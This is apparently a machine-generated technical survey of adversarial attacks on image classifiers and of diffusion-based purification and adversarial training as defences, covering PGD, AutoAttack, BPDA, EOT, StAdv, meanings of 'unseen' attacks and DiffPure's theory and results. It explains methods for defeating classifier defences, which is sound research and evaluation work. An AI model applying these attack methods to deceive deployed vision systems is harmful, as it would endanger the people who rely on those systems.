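# Diffusion-based purification and generative classifiers as defences against unseen attacks on image classifiers

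## Adversarial examples, diffusion models and the three datasets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Images are the best-studied case. A network that labels 95% of ordinary test pictures correctly can fail on nearly all of them once an attacker has adjusted the pixels by amounts that most people would not notice. In the early 2020s researchers began to build defences out of diffusion models, which are also behind many image generators. Purification passes the image through a diffusion model to remove the alteration, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. A generative classifier instead picks the class, or the label-relevant features, under which the image is most probable. Neither approach needs examples of an attack during training, so both might hold up against attacks that nobody planned for. How well they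 hold up depends heavily on how one measures it.

### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so x is a list of 3×32×32 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to x. The attack succeeds if f misclassifies x + δ and δ is in an allowed set. The size of that set is the budget, ε. The allowed set and the attacker's knowledge of the classifier together make up the threat model.

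Most work measures δ with the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The usual budgets for small images are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted for its public leaderboard. Image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so the ℓ∞ budget lets each value change by at most eight levels.

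The two budgets allow different sets of perturbations, and neither set contains the other. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Within the ℓ2 budget, an attacker could change every value by a little over two levels, or 254 of the values by eight levels each. The attacker could also change a single value by 127 levels, which the ℓ∞ budget rules out. A defence that holds under one budget can therefore fail under the other.

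Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no defence, Croce and colleagues report 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at ℓ2 = 0.5. In principle, robust accuracy should count only the images that no allowed perturbation can make the classifier get wrong. Computing that is NP-hard even for very small networks, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. This gives an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. Most disputes over diffusion-based defences are about whether the attacks tried against them were good enough.

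The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and all the details of any defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that this attacker knows the distribution of any random choices the defence makes when it runs, but not the particular draws. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, and must either query it and observe the outputs or craft the perturbation on another network and hope it transfers. White-box attacks should be stronger, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. When a black-box attack does better, it is a sign that the defence has degraded the gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

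### The attacks

**PGD.** Projected gradient descent computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image, takes a step that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever it has strayed outside. For ℓ∞ the update is

x^(k+1) = Π[ x^(k) + η · sign(∇L(x^(k), y)) ],

where y is the true label, η the step size and Π the projection back into the allowed set. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget and take somewhere between ten and a few hundred steps.

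**AutoAttack.** PGD can fail if its step size is badly chosen, or if the classifier is so confident that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings so that testers don't have to tune them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. These three use gradients and run for 100 iterations. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and sends up to 5,000 queries. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases,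 and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

**StAdv.** A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, but its ℓ2 distance from the original is large. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) builds an attack on this observation. The attack moves pixels instead of changing their values. It optimises a flow field, which gives each pixel a small displacement, and penalises differences between neighbouring displacements so that the image bends smoothly. It succeeded on about 99% of images against two undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

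**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)**, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced, attacks defences that contain a step with no usable gradient. It runs that step unchanged in the forward pass and replaces it with a simple differentiable function in the backward pass. If the defence is a preprocessor g whose output resembles its input, such as a purifier, the identity function is often a good enough replacement, and the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image g(x) as the gradient at x. This gradient is only approximate, and how much that weakens the attack became a serious question for diffusion models.

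**EOT.** *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. An ImageNet classifier mostly labelled the paper's 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. The attacker optimises the average result over many random transformations. Against a randomised defence, the defence's random draws replace the camera angles. At each step, the attacker samples several draws, often 20, and averages their gradients.

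Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients being missing, random or numerically useless. Their attacks, which included BPDA and EOT, broke six of the seven completely and one in part.

The RobustBench leaderboard excludes classifiers that make random choices or run an optimisation loop at prediction time, on the grounds that these features often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard attack tests them reliably. Most diffusion-based defences have at least one of these features, so an AutoAttack score is less reliable for them than for an ordinary network. They need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence.

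### Adversarial training

The standard defence, and the one that diffusion-based methods have to beat, is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that gives the highest loss for the current weights θ, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven PGD steps per image at ε = 8 levels.

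Their larger network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was 50.0% accurate under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. When they computed the seven-step perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%, so having the real weights let the white-box attacker lower it by a further 14.2 points. Larger networks and extra data later raised these figures. The top entry on RobustBench in 2021 reached 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy at the same ℓ∞ budget.

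Adversarial training withstood the attacks of 2018, which broke most other defences. Its weakness is that the defender must choose the set of allowed perturbations in advance. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures. Spatial attacks such as StAdv differ even more from ℓ∞ examples. One way to avoid this choice is to use a model of what ordinary images look like, trained without any attacks.

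### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Its forward process takes a clean image x and adds Gaussian noise in T small steps, on a schedule of small numbers β_1, …, β_T. As Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, set it out, each step shrinks the current image by a factor √(1−β_t) and adds noise of variance β_t. Write α_t for 1−β_t and ᾱ_t for the product α_1·α_2·…·α_t. The steps then collapse into one formula:

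x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · n,

where n is standard Gaussian noise (most papers call it ε, a letter that the budget has already taken). The collapse works because the shrinking factors multiply and independent Gaussian noises add up to another Gaussian. At small t the image is slightly grainy. By t = T, ᾱ_t is close to zero and almost nothing of the image remains.

To train a diffusion model, one draws an image, a random noise level t and a noise sample n, combines them into the noisy image x_t, and has a network n_θ(x_t, t) predict n. The loss is the squared error ‖n − n_θ(x_t, t)‖², averaged over images, noise levels and noise samples. Training needs no labels, though the network can take one as an extra input.

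To generate an image one starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards. In the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), the standard version with discrete steps, each backward step is

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · n_θ(x_t, t) ] + σ_t · z.

The bracket subtracts part of the predicted noise, and the last term adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t, which the schedule sets. This fresh noise makes two runs from the same starting point end in different images.

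The same network also estimates the score, the gradient of log p(x_t) with respect to the noisy image, which points towards more probable noisy images. For a known clean image, differentiating the Gaussian density gives −n/√(1−ᾱ_t). Training with squared error makes the network output the average n given x_t, so −n_θ(x_t, t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) estimates the score. Another family of models treats time as continuous and writes the backward process as a stochastic differential equation with the score in its drift term. Both families appear among the defences.

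Many of the defences also need the probability p(x) that the model assigns to a given image x. Computing log p(x) exactly is infeasible because it would require summing over every noisy path that could have ended in x, but a lower bound can be derived in four steps.

1. Jensen's inequality replaces the log of that sum with an average over the paths that the forward process actually produces from x. The average can only be smaller.
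2. The average splits into one term per noise level. Each term compares the model's backward step with the correct backward step, which is a known Gaussian once x is given.
3. Both steps are Gaussians with the same fixed variance, so the comparison reduces to the squared distance between their means.
4. The means differ only through the noise prediction, so the squared distance is a multiple of the squared prediction error.

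The result is

log p(x) ≥ −E[ w_t · ‖n_θ(x_t, t) − n‖² ] + C,

with the expectation taken over noise levels and noise samples. The weights w_t depend on the schedule, and C is a constant that is small enough to ignore. An image that the model denoises well on average therefore gets a high bound. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalDiff*, use the same inequality with hidden features as extra inputs to the network, and like many others they set every w_t to 1. That is convenient and usually works, but what comes out is then a reweighted stand-in for the bound. The bound itself may also lie some way below the true log p(x), by an amount that can vary from image to image. And since it is an average over noise levels and random samples, a reliable estimate takes many runs of the network.

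### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, birds, cats, dogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images at the same size but has 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 39,209 training images in 43 classes of road sign. Its colour photographs vary in size, and Zhang and colleagues equalised their contrast and resized them to 32 by 32 pixels.

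Images this small keep the computation manageable. A single AutoAttack run against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network took Croce and colleagues 11.8 hours on one GPU, and that network needs only one pass per prediction. CausalDiff, a diffusion-based classifier, makes 5 updates to clean the image and then 10 to infer its hidden features. It averages each of those 10 over 10 noise levels, so a prediction takes 105 passes through the denoising network. If every pass took the same time, the AutoAttack run would take about seven weeks. An attacker who takes 100 steps and averages over 20 random draws per step would need 210,000 forward passes for one image, and would have to differentiate through all of them. This also requires a lot of memory, because the ordinary way of computing a gradient stores every intermediate state of the purification. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common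 size for larger benchmarks, has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

The computation required also limits how many images researchers test. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 at random, following earlier practice. At a robust accuracy of 80%, the sampling error is roughly ±3.5 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one defence is better than another unless both were tested on the same images. Du and colleagues used 60 images in one of their comparisons, which makes the sampling error even larger.

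*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's generalise poorly to higher resolutions, where gradient-based perturbations appear to become easier to detect. It also calls the 8/255 budget unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot AutoAttack's images almost every time. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark's realism, but it matters less for comparing defences, because a defence that fails at a large budget may still be useful at a smaller one, and the ranking can be informative either way.

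## What makes an attack unseen

Papers on diffusion-based defences often claim robustness to "unseen" attacks, a word with several meanings. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence did not know of it and a human would still give the altered image its original label. Taken literally, this definition excludes nearly all tests that designers run themselves, because they know of every attack they run. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested CausalDiff in 2024 with StAdv, which dates from 2018. They and most others use "unseen" to mean that the attack was not used in training.

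### Five senses of "unseen"

**Another norm.** How new an ℓ2 attack is to a network trained on ℓ∞ examples depends on the attack's budget, because the sets of perturbations allowed under the two norms overlap. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 in ℓ∞. It was 50.98% accurate under that attack and 59.36% accurate under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used an ℓ2 budget of 1, and their ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy fell from 49.0% under the ℓ∞ attack to 19.2% under the ℓ2 attack. The networks differ, but the doubled budget is probably the main reason for the lower ℓ2 accuracy. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 is therefore a weak test of an ℓ∞-trained network's robustness to unseen attacks.

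Dai and colleagues also treat a known attack with a larger budget as new, for example ℓ∞ at 12/255 after training at 8/255. The larger set of allowed perturbations contains the smaller one, so accuracy cannot rise. If the budget is so large that people hesitate over the label, the classifier's answer is no longer clearly an error. Very small budgets can also mislead. Kang and colleagues found that an ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist Elastic, a smoothed spatial attack, until they raised the distortion size.

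StAdv moves pixels, so neither norm describes it well. Mixtures of attacks are harder to classify as seen or unseen. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on both ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. Accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one of the two for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each. Training had included both kinds of change but never the combination. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise (ℓ1 is the sum of absolute changes) lowered accuracy by only about three points. That fits their proof that mixing two such norms gains the attacker nothing against a linear classifier.

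A natural corruption such as fog becomes an attack when someone searches for the version that most harms the classifier. Kang and colleagues took an algorithm that renders random fog and optimised its parameters until the classifier erred. The optimised fog produced confident mistakes, although random fog did little harm. Accuracy under random fog therefore measures something different from accuracy under an optimised attack, yet Zhang and colleagues average accuracy under ordinary fog with accuracy under two AutoAttack variants on GTSRB.

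**An attack written after the defence** can use a familiar norm and budget and differ only in how it finds perturbations. Dai and colleagues give each attack P a discovery time T(P), so that at time t the defender knows the set K(t) = {P : T(P) ≤ t}. AutoAttack against a PGD-trained network at the same budget is a borderline case, because the algorithm is new but the set of allowed perturbations is not. Few people would call it unseen. The distinction matters more for a purifier, because a better way of computing gradients through it can uncover adversarial examples that were already in the old set. A defence can therefore pass every other test in this list and still fail this one.

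### Average and union accuracy

A defence that faces several attacks needs a summary score. Let r_i(x) be 1 if the classifier labels image x correctly after attack i, and 0 otherwise. For n attacks,

average accuracy = E[ (1/n) · Σ_i r_i(x) ],

union accuracy = E[ min_i r_i(x) ].

Union accuracy, also called worst-case accuracy, is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. Tramèr and Boneh consider this the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image.

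Average accuracy across attacks can be much higher than union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack. Dai and colleagues tested an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network with twelve attacks and found an average accuracy of 44.25% and a union accuracy of 0.10%. The network's accuracy was 0.79% under StAdv and 80.30% under an attack called Glitch. Without Glitch the average would be 41.0%, so the average depends a good deal on which attacks the tester includes. Adding an attack can raise the average, but it can never raise the union accuracy.

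Union accuracy cannot be higher than the lowest accuracy under any single attack, or lower than 100% minus the sum of the error rates. If a classifier is 80% accurate under one attack and 70% under another, its union accuracy is between 50% and 70%, depending on how many images it misclassifies under both. Calculating the exact value requires per-image results. Union accuracy can also make networks hard to rank, because the scores can all be very low. Every network in that comparison scored below 9% over the same twelve attacks.

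### The argument from attack-free training

Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Their case for purification against unseen attacks runs roughly as follows:

1. Adversarial training makes a network robust to the attacks used in training, and to little else.
2. A purifier's training uses clean images only.
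3. So every attack is equally new to a purifier.
4. So a purifier should resist unseen attacks as well as any others.

### How far adversarial training transfers

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the same type of network in several ways on CIFAR-10 and attacked each version. They used budgets of 8/255 for the ℓ∞ attack and 1 for the ℓ2 attack, and kept the original settings for StAdv and a recolouring attack. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the union covers all four attacks.

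| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| All four, worst for each image | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
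| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Training against either norm helps little against StAdv, and StAdv training gives almost no robustness under either norm. Stronger adversarial training does not close the gap between robustness to the training attack and robustness to other attacks, and can even widen it. Zhang and colleagues tested an ℓ∞-trained network that was 70.90% accurate under ℓ∞ AutoAttack and 2.93% accurate under StAdv. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Kang and colleagues scored each network's accuracy under an attack relative to the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. When they raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 8 to 32 levels, the score against ℓ∞ rose from 82.6 to 88.1, while the mean score over six other attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8.

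Adversarial training can transfer to attacks not used in training, but it does so unevenly, and the designer can't easily tell in advance where it will fail. Both norm-trained networks in the table are more than 50% accurate under recolouring, which neither trained on. In Kang and colleagues' tests, ℓ2 training raised the mean score over the six other attacks from 14.0 to 50.7.

An obvious defence is to train on more attacks. Tramèr and Boneh tried training on the examples from all attacks, and training only on whichever example gives the highest loss for each image. They used ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 and ℓ1 attacks at 2000/255 on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on a single attack reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against their own attack. If there were no trade-off between the two kinds of robustness, one network could therefore have had a union accuracy, meaning the share of images it classifies correctly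 under both attacks, of 66.2%. Training on the worst example gave a union accuracy of 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for training on ℓ∞ alone. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that random restarts might lower such figures, though Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

They also prove that a trade-off can be unavoidable. In their toy problem with two classes, one strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all the weak features enough to reverse their correlation with the label but can hardly change the strong one, so a classifier that relies on the weak features fails. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but barely changes the sum of the weak ones, so a classifier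 that relies on the strong feature fails. At these budgets, every classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least one half, no better than always guessing the same class. Photographs may not behave like this, so the proof shows only that more training cannot always remove the trade-off.

Training time for both versions grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and the gains can be small. When Kang and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, they used twice as much compute as for ℓ2 alone, and the mean score over the six other attacks rose from 50.7 to 50.9.

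**Training on a perceptual distance.** Laidlaw and colleagues instead replaced the norm with one broad set, meant to contain every change that people would not notice. They approximate human judgement with a distance called LPIPS. One runs both images through a network, rescales the activations at each position of each layer to length one, divides by the square root of the layer's area, and joins everything into one long vector φ(x). The distance is then

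d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Perceptual adversarial training keeps the nested problem of ordinary adversarial training but allows any x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Projecting onto the set of allowed images is difficult, so the inner attack maximises the loss minus a penalty, λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε). The network that computes φ can be the classifier itself or a separate one such as AlexNet, an older image classifier. In a test of the distance, people saw two images for a second each and said whether they were the same. This gave about 14,000 judgements, and the share of "different" answers correlated with the AlexNet distance at r = 0.94.

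As the table shows, both versions match or beat training on all four attacks, in about a quarter of the time. Both are less accurate against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 than networks trained on those norms, and the AlexNet version also loses much clean accuracy. The paper's headline comparison somewhat overstates the gain over the ℓ2-trained network, which is about 15 points instead of 23. It gives that network a mean of 25.3% over unseen attacks, against 48.5% for the AlexNet version, but the three relevant entries in the table average 33.6%. Dividing their sum by four gives about 25.3%.

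Whether StAdv is unseen here is debatable. Training included no StAdv images, but the perceptual set is meant to contain nearly all of them. That set is still the designer's choice. A stronger perceptual attack, tested at an LPIPS budget of 0.5, reduced the accuracy of the two perceptually trained networks to 2.1% and 9.8%.

In more recent work, Dai and colleagues accept that some attacks will be unforeseen. They prove that, up to constants and sampling error, the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most the sum of how far each attack can move the network's output scores. They therefore penalise that movement during training. With ℓ2 training, the penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23% and union accuracy over four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. But ℓ2 training directly reduces only the ℓ2 part of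 the sum, so the theorem gives no guarantee for StAdv. At half the penalty weight, StAdv accuracy was 17.44% and union accuracy over the twelve attacks was 5.94%.

When a new attack appears, the network is fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut ℓ2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.45% without the penalty, and from 69.84% to 62.22% with it. Over a sequence of four attacks, fine-tuning with the penalty on only the newest attack each time ended at a union accuracy of 19.2%. Including the earlier attacks raised this to 34.92%, after a total of 27 hours of training. Training on all four from scratch gave 37.44% after 61 hours.

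### Where attacks enter a purifier

DiffPure's weights are trained only on clean images, but its noise level can be chosen using attacks. The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the object, and Nie and colleagues found that the best amount varied with the attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.15 for StAdv and 0.1 or less for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A designer who picks the noise level by measuring robust accuracy against those attacks has used them to build the defence, even though the diffusion model was not trained on them.

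Other defences use attacks in training. Nie and colleagues also placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, which improved robust accuracy against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Only the classifier was trained on attacks, but those attacks still do not count as unseen for the combined defence. ADBM trains the purifier on generated adversarial examples. An attack is then unseen only if it differs from those examples, as with adversarial training, so the evidence on poor transfer becomes relevant again. The purifier may still transfer better, since it learns to restore images instead of learning a decision boundary, but that needs testing on attacks unlike those in its training.

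### From equally new to equally robust

The step from "equally new" to "equally robust" is the weakest part of the argument. An ordinary classifier also trains only on clean images, so every attack is equally new to it, yet its accuracy is close to zero throughout the table above. So training without attacks can't be what makes a purifier robust. The argument works only if purification removes perturbations of every kind, including those an attacker designs to survive it.

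An attacker who knows the purifier g and the classifier f can treat them as a single function and look for

max over allowed δ of L( f(g(x + δ)), y ).

Attacking the purifier g and the classifier together is the usual attack applied to a longer function, and the attacker can run it however g was trained. If g is random, the attacker averages over its draws, and if its gradient is hard to compute, the attacker needs more memory or a good approximation. Nie and colleagues accept this and test DiffPure with attacks that compute gradients through the whole purification process and average them over 20 draws. Their claim of robustness therefore depends on how strong those attacks were, and an argument about how the purifier was trained can't replace that evidence.

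A purifier can also have weaknesses that come from its own design. In tests by Nie and colleagues, DiffPure was 70.0% accurate under ℓ∞, 70.9% under ℓ2 and 55.0% under StAdv, although it had been trained on none of these attacks. They also say that it cannot handle colour corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. Adversarial training on a norm, though narrow, gave fair protection against recolouring.

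The argument does support the weaker claim that a purifier's accuracy should vary less across kinds of attack than an adversarially trained classifier's. Adversarial training favours the attacks it uses, whereas a purifier trained on clean images has no such bias. The purifier's accuracy could still be low against every kind of attack.

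## Purification by adding noise and removing it

Purifiers existed before diffusion models. PixelDefend (2018) changes pixels one at a time, within a small distance of the input, towards values more probable under an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Defense-GAN (2018) searches the outputs of a generative adversarial network for the image closest to the input, and the classifier labels that image instead. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2021) used an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to probable images. They lowered the input's energy with Langevin dynamics, which takes many small gradient steps and adds a little noise to each. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) replaced the energy with a network that estimates the score directly. Reported robustness improved along with the generative models. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues list accuracies of 9.0%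 for PixelDefend, 54.9% for the energy-based purifier and 70.0% for the score-based one, all under BPDA combined with EOT.

### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure uses an existing diffusion model and changes neither that model nor the classifier. Time t runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (almost pure noise), and the noise rate β(t) rises linearly. To classify an image x_a that may contain a perturbation, DiffPure does the following:

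1. It draws Gaussian noise n and computes x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x_a + √(1−α(t\*)) · n, where α(t\*) = exp(−∫β(s)ds), with the integral running from 0 to t\*. This is the continuous version of the one-line noising formula for discrete steps.
2. It starts from x(t\*) and solves the reverse equation back to t = 0: dx = −½β(t)·[x + 2s(x, t)]dt + √β(t)·dw. Here s is the network's estimate of the score, dt is negative and dw is fresh noise. The step size is 0.001, so t\* = 0.1 takes 100 passes through the network.
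3. It passes the result to the classifier.

At t\* = 0.1, one CIFAR-10 prediction took 10.56 seconds on a V100 GPU, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first concerns the distributions p_t and q_t of clean and attacked images after noising up to time t. Their KL divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are equal, changes at the rate

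∂KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t = −½β(t) · E‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖² ≤ 0.

Adding noise therefore always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But the theorem holds for any two distributions, including pictures of cats and dogs, so the noise that hides the attack also hides the class. The theorem also doesn't give a noise level that removes the attack but preserves the class.

The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

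‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · C_s,

where δ is the perturbation, γ is half the integral of β up to t\*, C grows with the number of pixel values, and C_s is twice the largest length that the score can have. The proof splits the reverse equation into a linear part and a score part. The linear part undoes the shrinking, which leaves the clean image, the whole perturbation and the noise from both directions. The proof then adds the largest possible contribution of the score part as if it were a further error.

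This makes the bound very loose, because in practice the score part removes the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image at t\* = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the middle term alone is about 27. Spread over 3,072 values, that is a typical change of 0.5 per value on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to turn one object into another. The bound is lowest at t\* = 0, where DiffPure returns the attacked image unchanged. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that the bound can never fall below the size of the perturbation, so it does not show that purification removes anything.

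### What the noise does to a perturbation

The amount of noise added depends on the noise schedule and the stopping time t\*. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives the usual schedule as β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02 per step over 1,000 steps, which corresponds to 0.1 to 20 in continuous time. At t\* = 0.1, the integral of β is 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² ≈ 0.11. The forward process therefore multiplies the pixel values by e^(−0.055) ≈ 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − e^(−0.11)) ≈ 0.32.

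Diffusion models of this kind normally work with pixel values between −1 and 1. On that scale a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.063, and it shrinks to 0.059 when the image is scaled down as noise is added. The noise added to each value is more than five times larger, so it hides the perturbation at any single pixel.

The perturbation as a whole is still large compared with the noise. If it changes all 3,072 values by the full amount, its length after shrinking is √3072 × 0.059 ≈ 3.3. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so its standard deviation along the direction of the perturbation is still only 0.32, and the perturbation is about ten standard deviations long. Anyone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could tell the noised clean image from the noised perturbed image almost without error. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 comes to about three standard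 deviations. To reduce the ℓ∞ perturbation to a single standard deviation, t\* would have to be about 0.5, which shrinks the image to 28% of its original contrast and gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.96.

Adding noise does not by itself erase an adversarial perturbation, so the denoiser must also remove it. It often does, because the network estimates the average noise consistent with its noisy input. If natural images hardly vary along the direction of the perturbation, this estimate will include most of the component in that direction. This works well against a perturbation computed on the classifier alone, but an attacker who knows the denoiser can search for directions that it keeps. Whether the outputs return to the set of natural images must be measured separately.

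### Choosing t\*

Since neither theorem gives a value for t\*, designers find it by experiment. Nie and colleagues found that as t\* rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. Increasing t\* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT from 77.43% to 81.40%. They used 0.1 for their main ℓ∞ results, 0.075 for ℓ2, and 0.125 when they needed a single value for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv.

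The best value also depends on how good the attack is. Lee and Kim varied the noise from 30 to 300 forward steps out of 1,000 and attacked with PGD and EOT, using five denoising steps in both the defence and the attack. Robust accuracy peaked at 200 steps, or t\* = 0.2, about twice the noise time that looked best against the original attacks. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 44.77% at 100 steps and 50.43% at 200. By the calculation above, a full ℓ∞ perturbation is still about five standard deviations long at 200 steps, so even with this much noise, removing the perturbation depends heavily on the denoiser.

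Adding more noise lowers clean accuracy, but a defender can recover some of it by purifying the image several times and combining the predictions. At 200 steps, using 40 runs instead of one raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points and left robust accuracy about the same, but took 40 times the computation.

### The original results

DiffPure initially appeared to clearly outperform adversarial training. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, a widely used convolutional network, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of that size without extra data reached 65.24% on the same 512 images. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure's lead was 4.69 percentage points. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, the two approaches performed about equally, at 78.58% and 78.32%.

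The attacks computed gradients through the purifier with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation instead of storing every intermediate image. The reported accuracy is the lower of the results under the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for randomised defences. AutoAttack perturbations computed on the classifier alone were almost harmless, leaving accuracy at 89.58%.

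These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the adjoint gradients were less accurate than they seemed, and later attacks with better gradients lowered the 70.64% to 46.84%. The claim that purification helps an adversarially trained classifier has not held up either. Lee and Kim found that one such classifier was 69.03% accurate without purification, 58.24% with 100 steps of noise and 52.97% with 200. A plausible reason is that purification alters the image in ways that were absent from the classifier's training, and gives the attacker a second network to exploit.

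### Randomness and the choice of sampler

Every diffusion model also has a deterministic reverse equation, which gives the same distribution of images at each time as the random reverse process but adds no fresh noise. When Nie and colleagues used it, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. The drop could also mean that randomness made their attack less effective.

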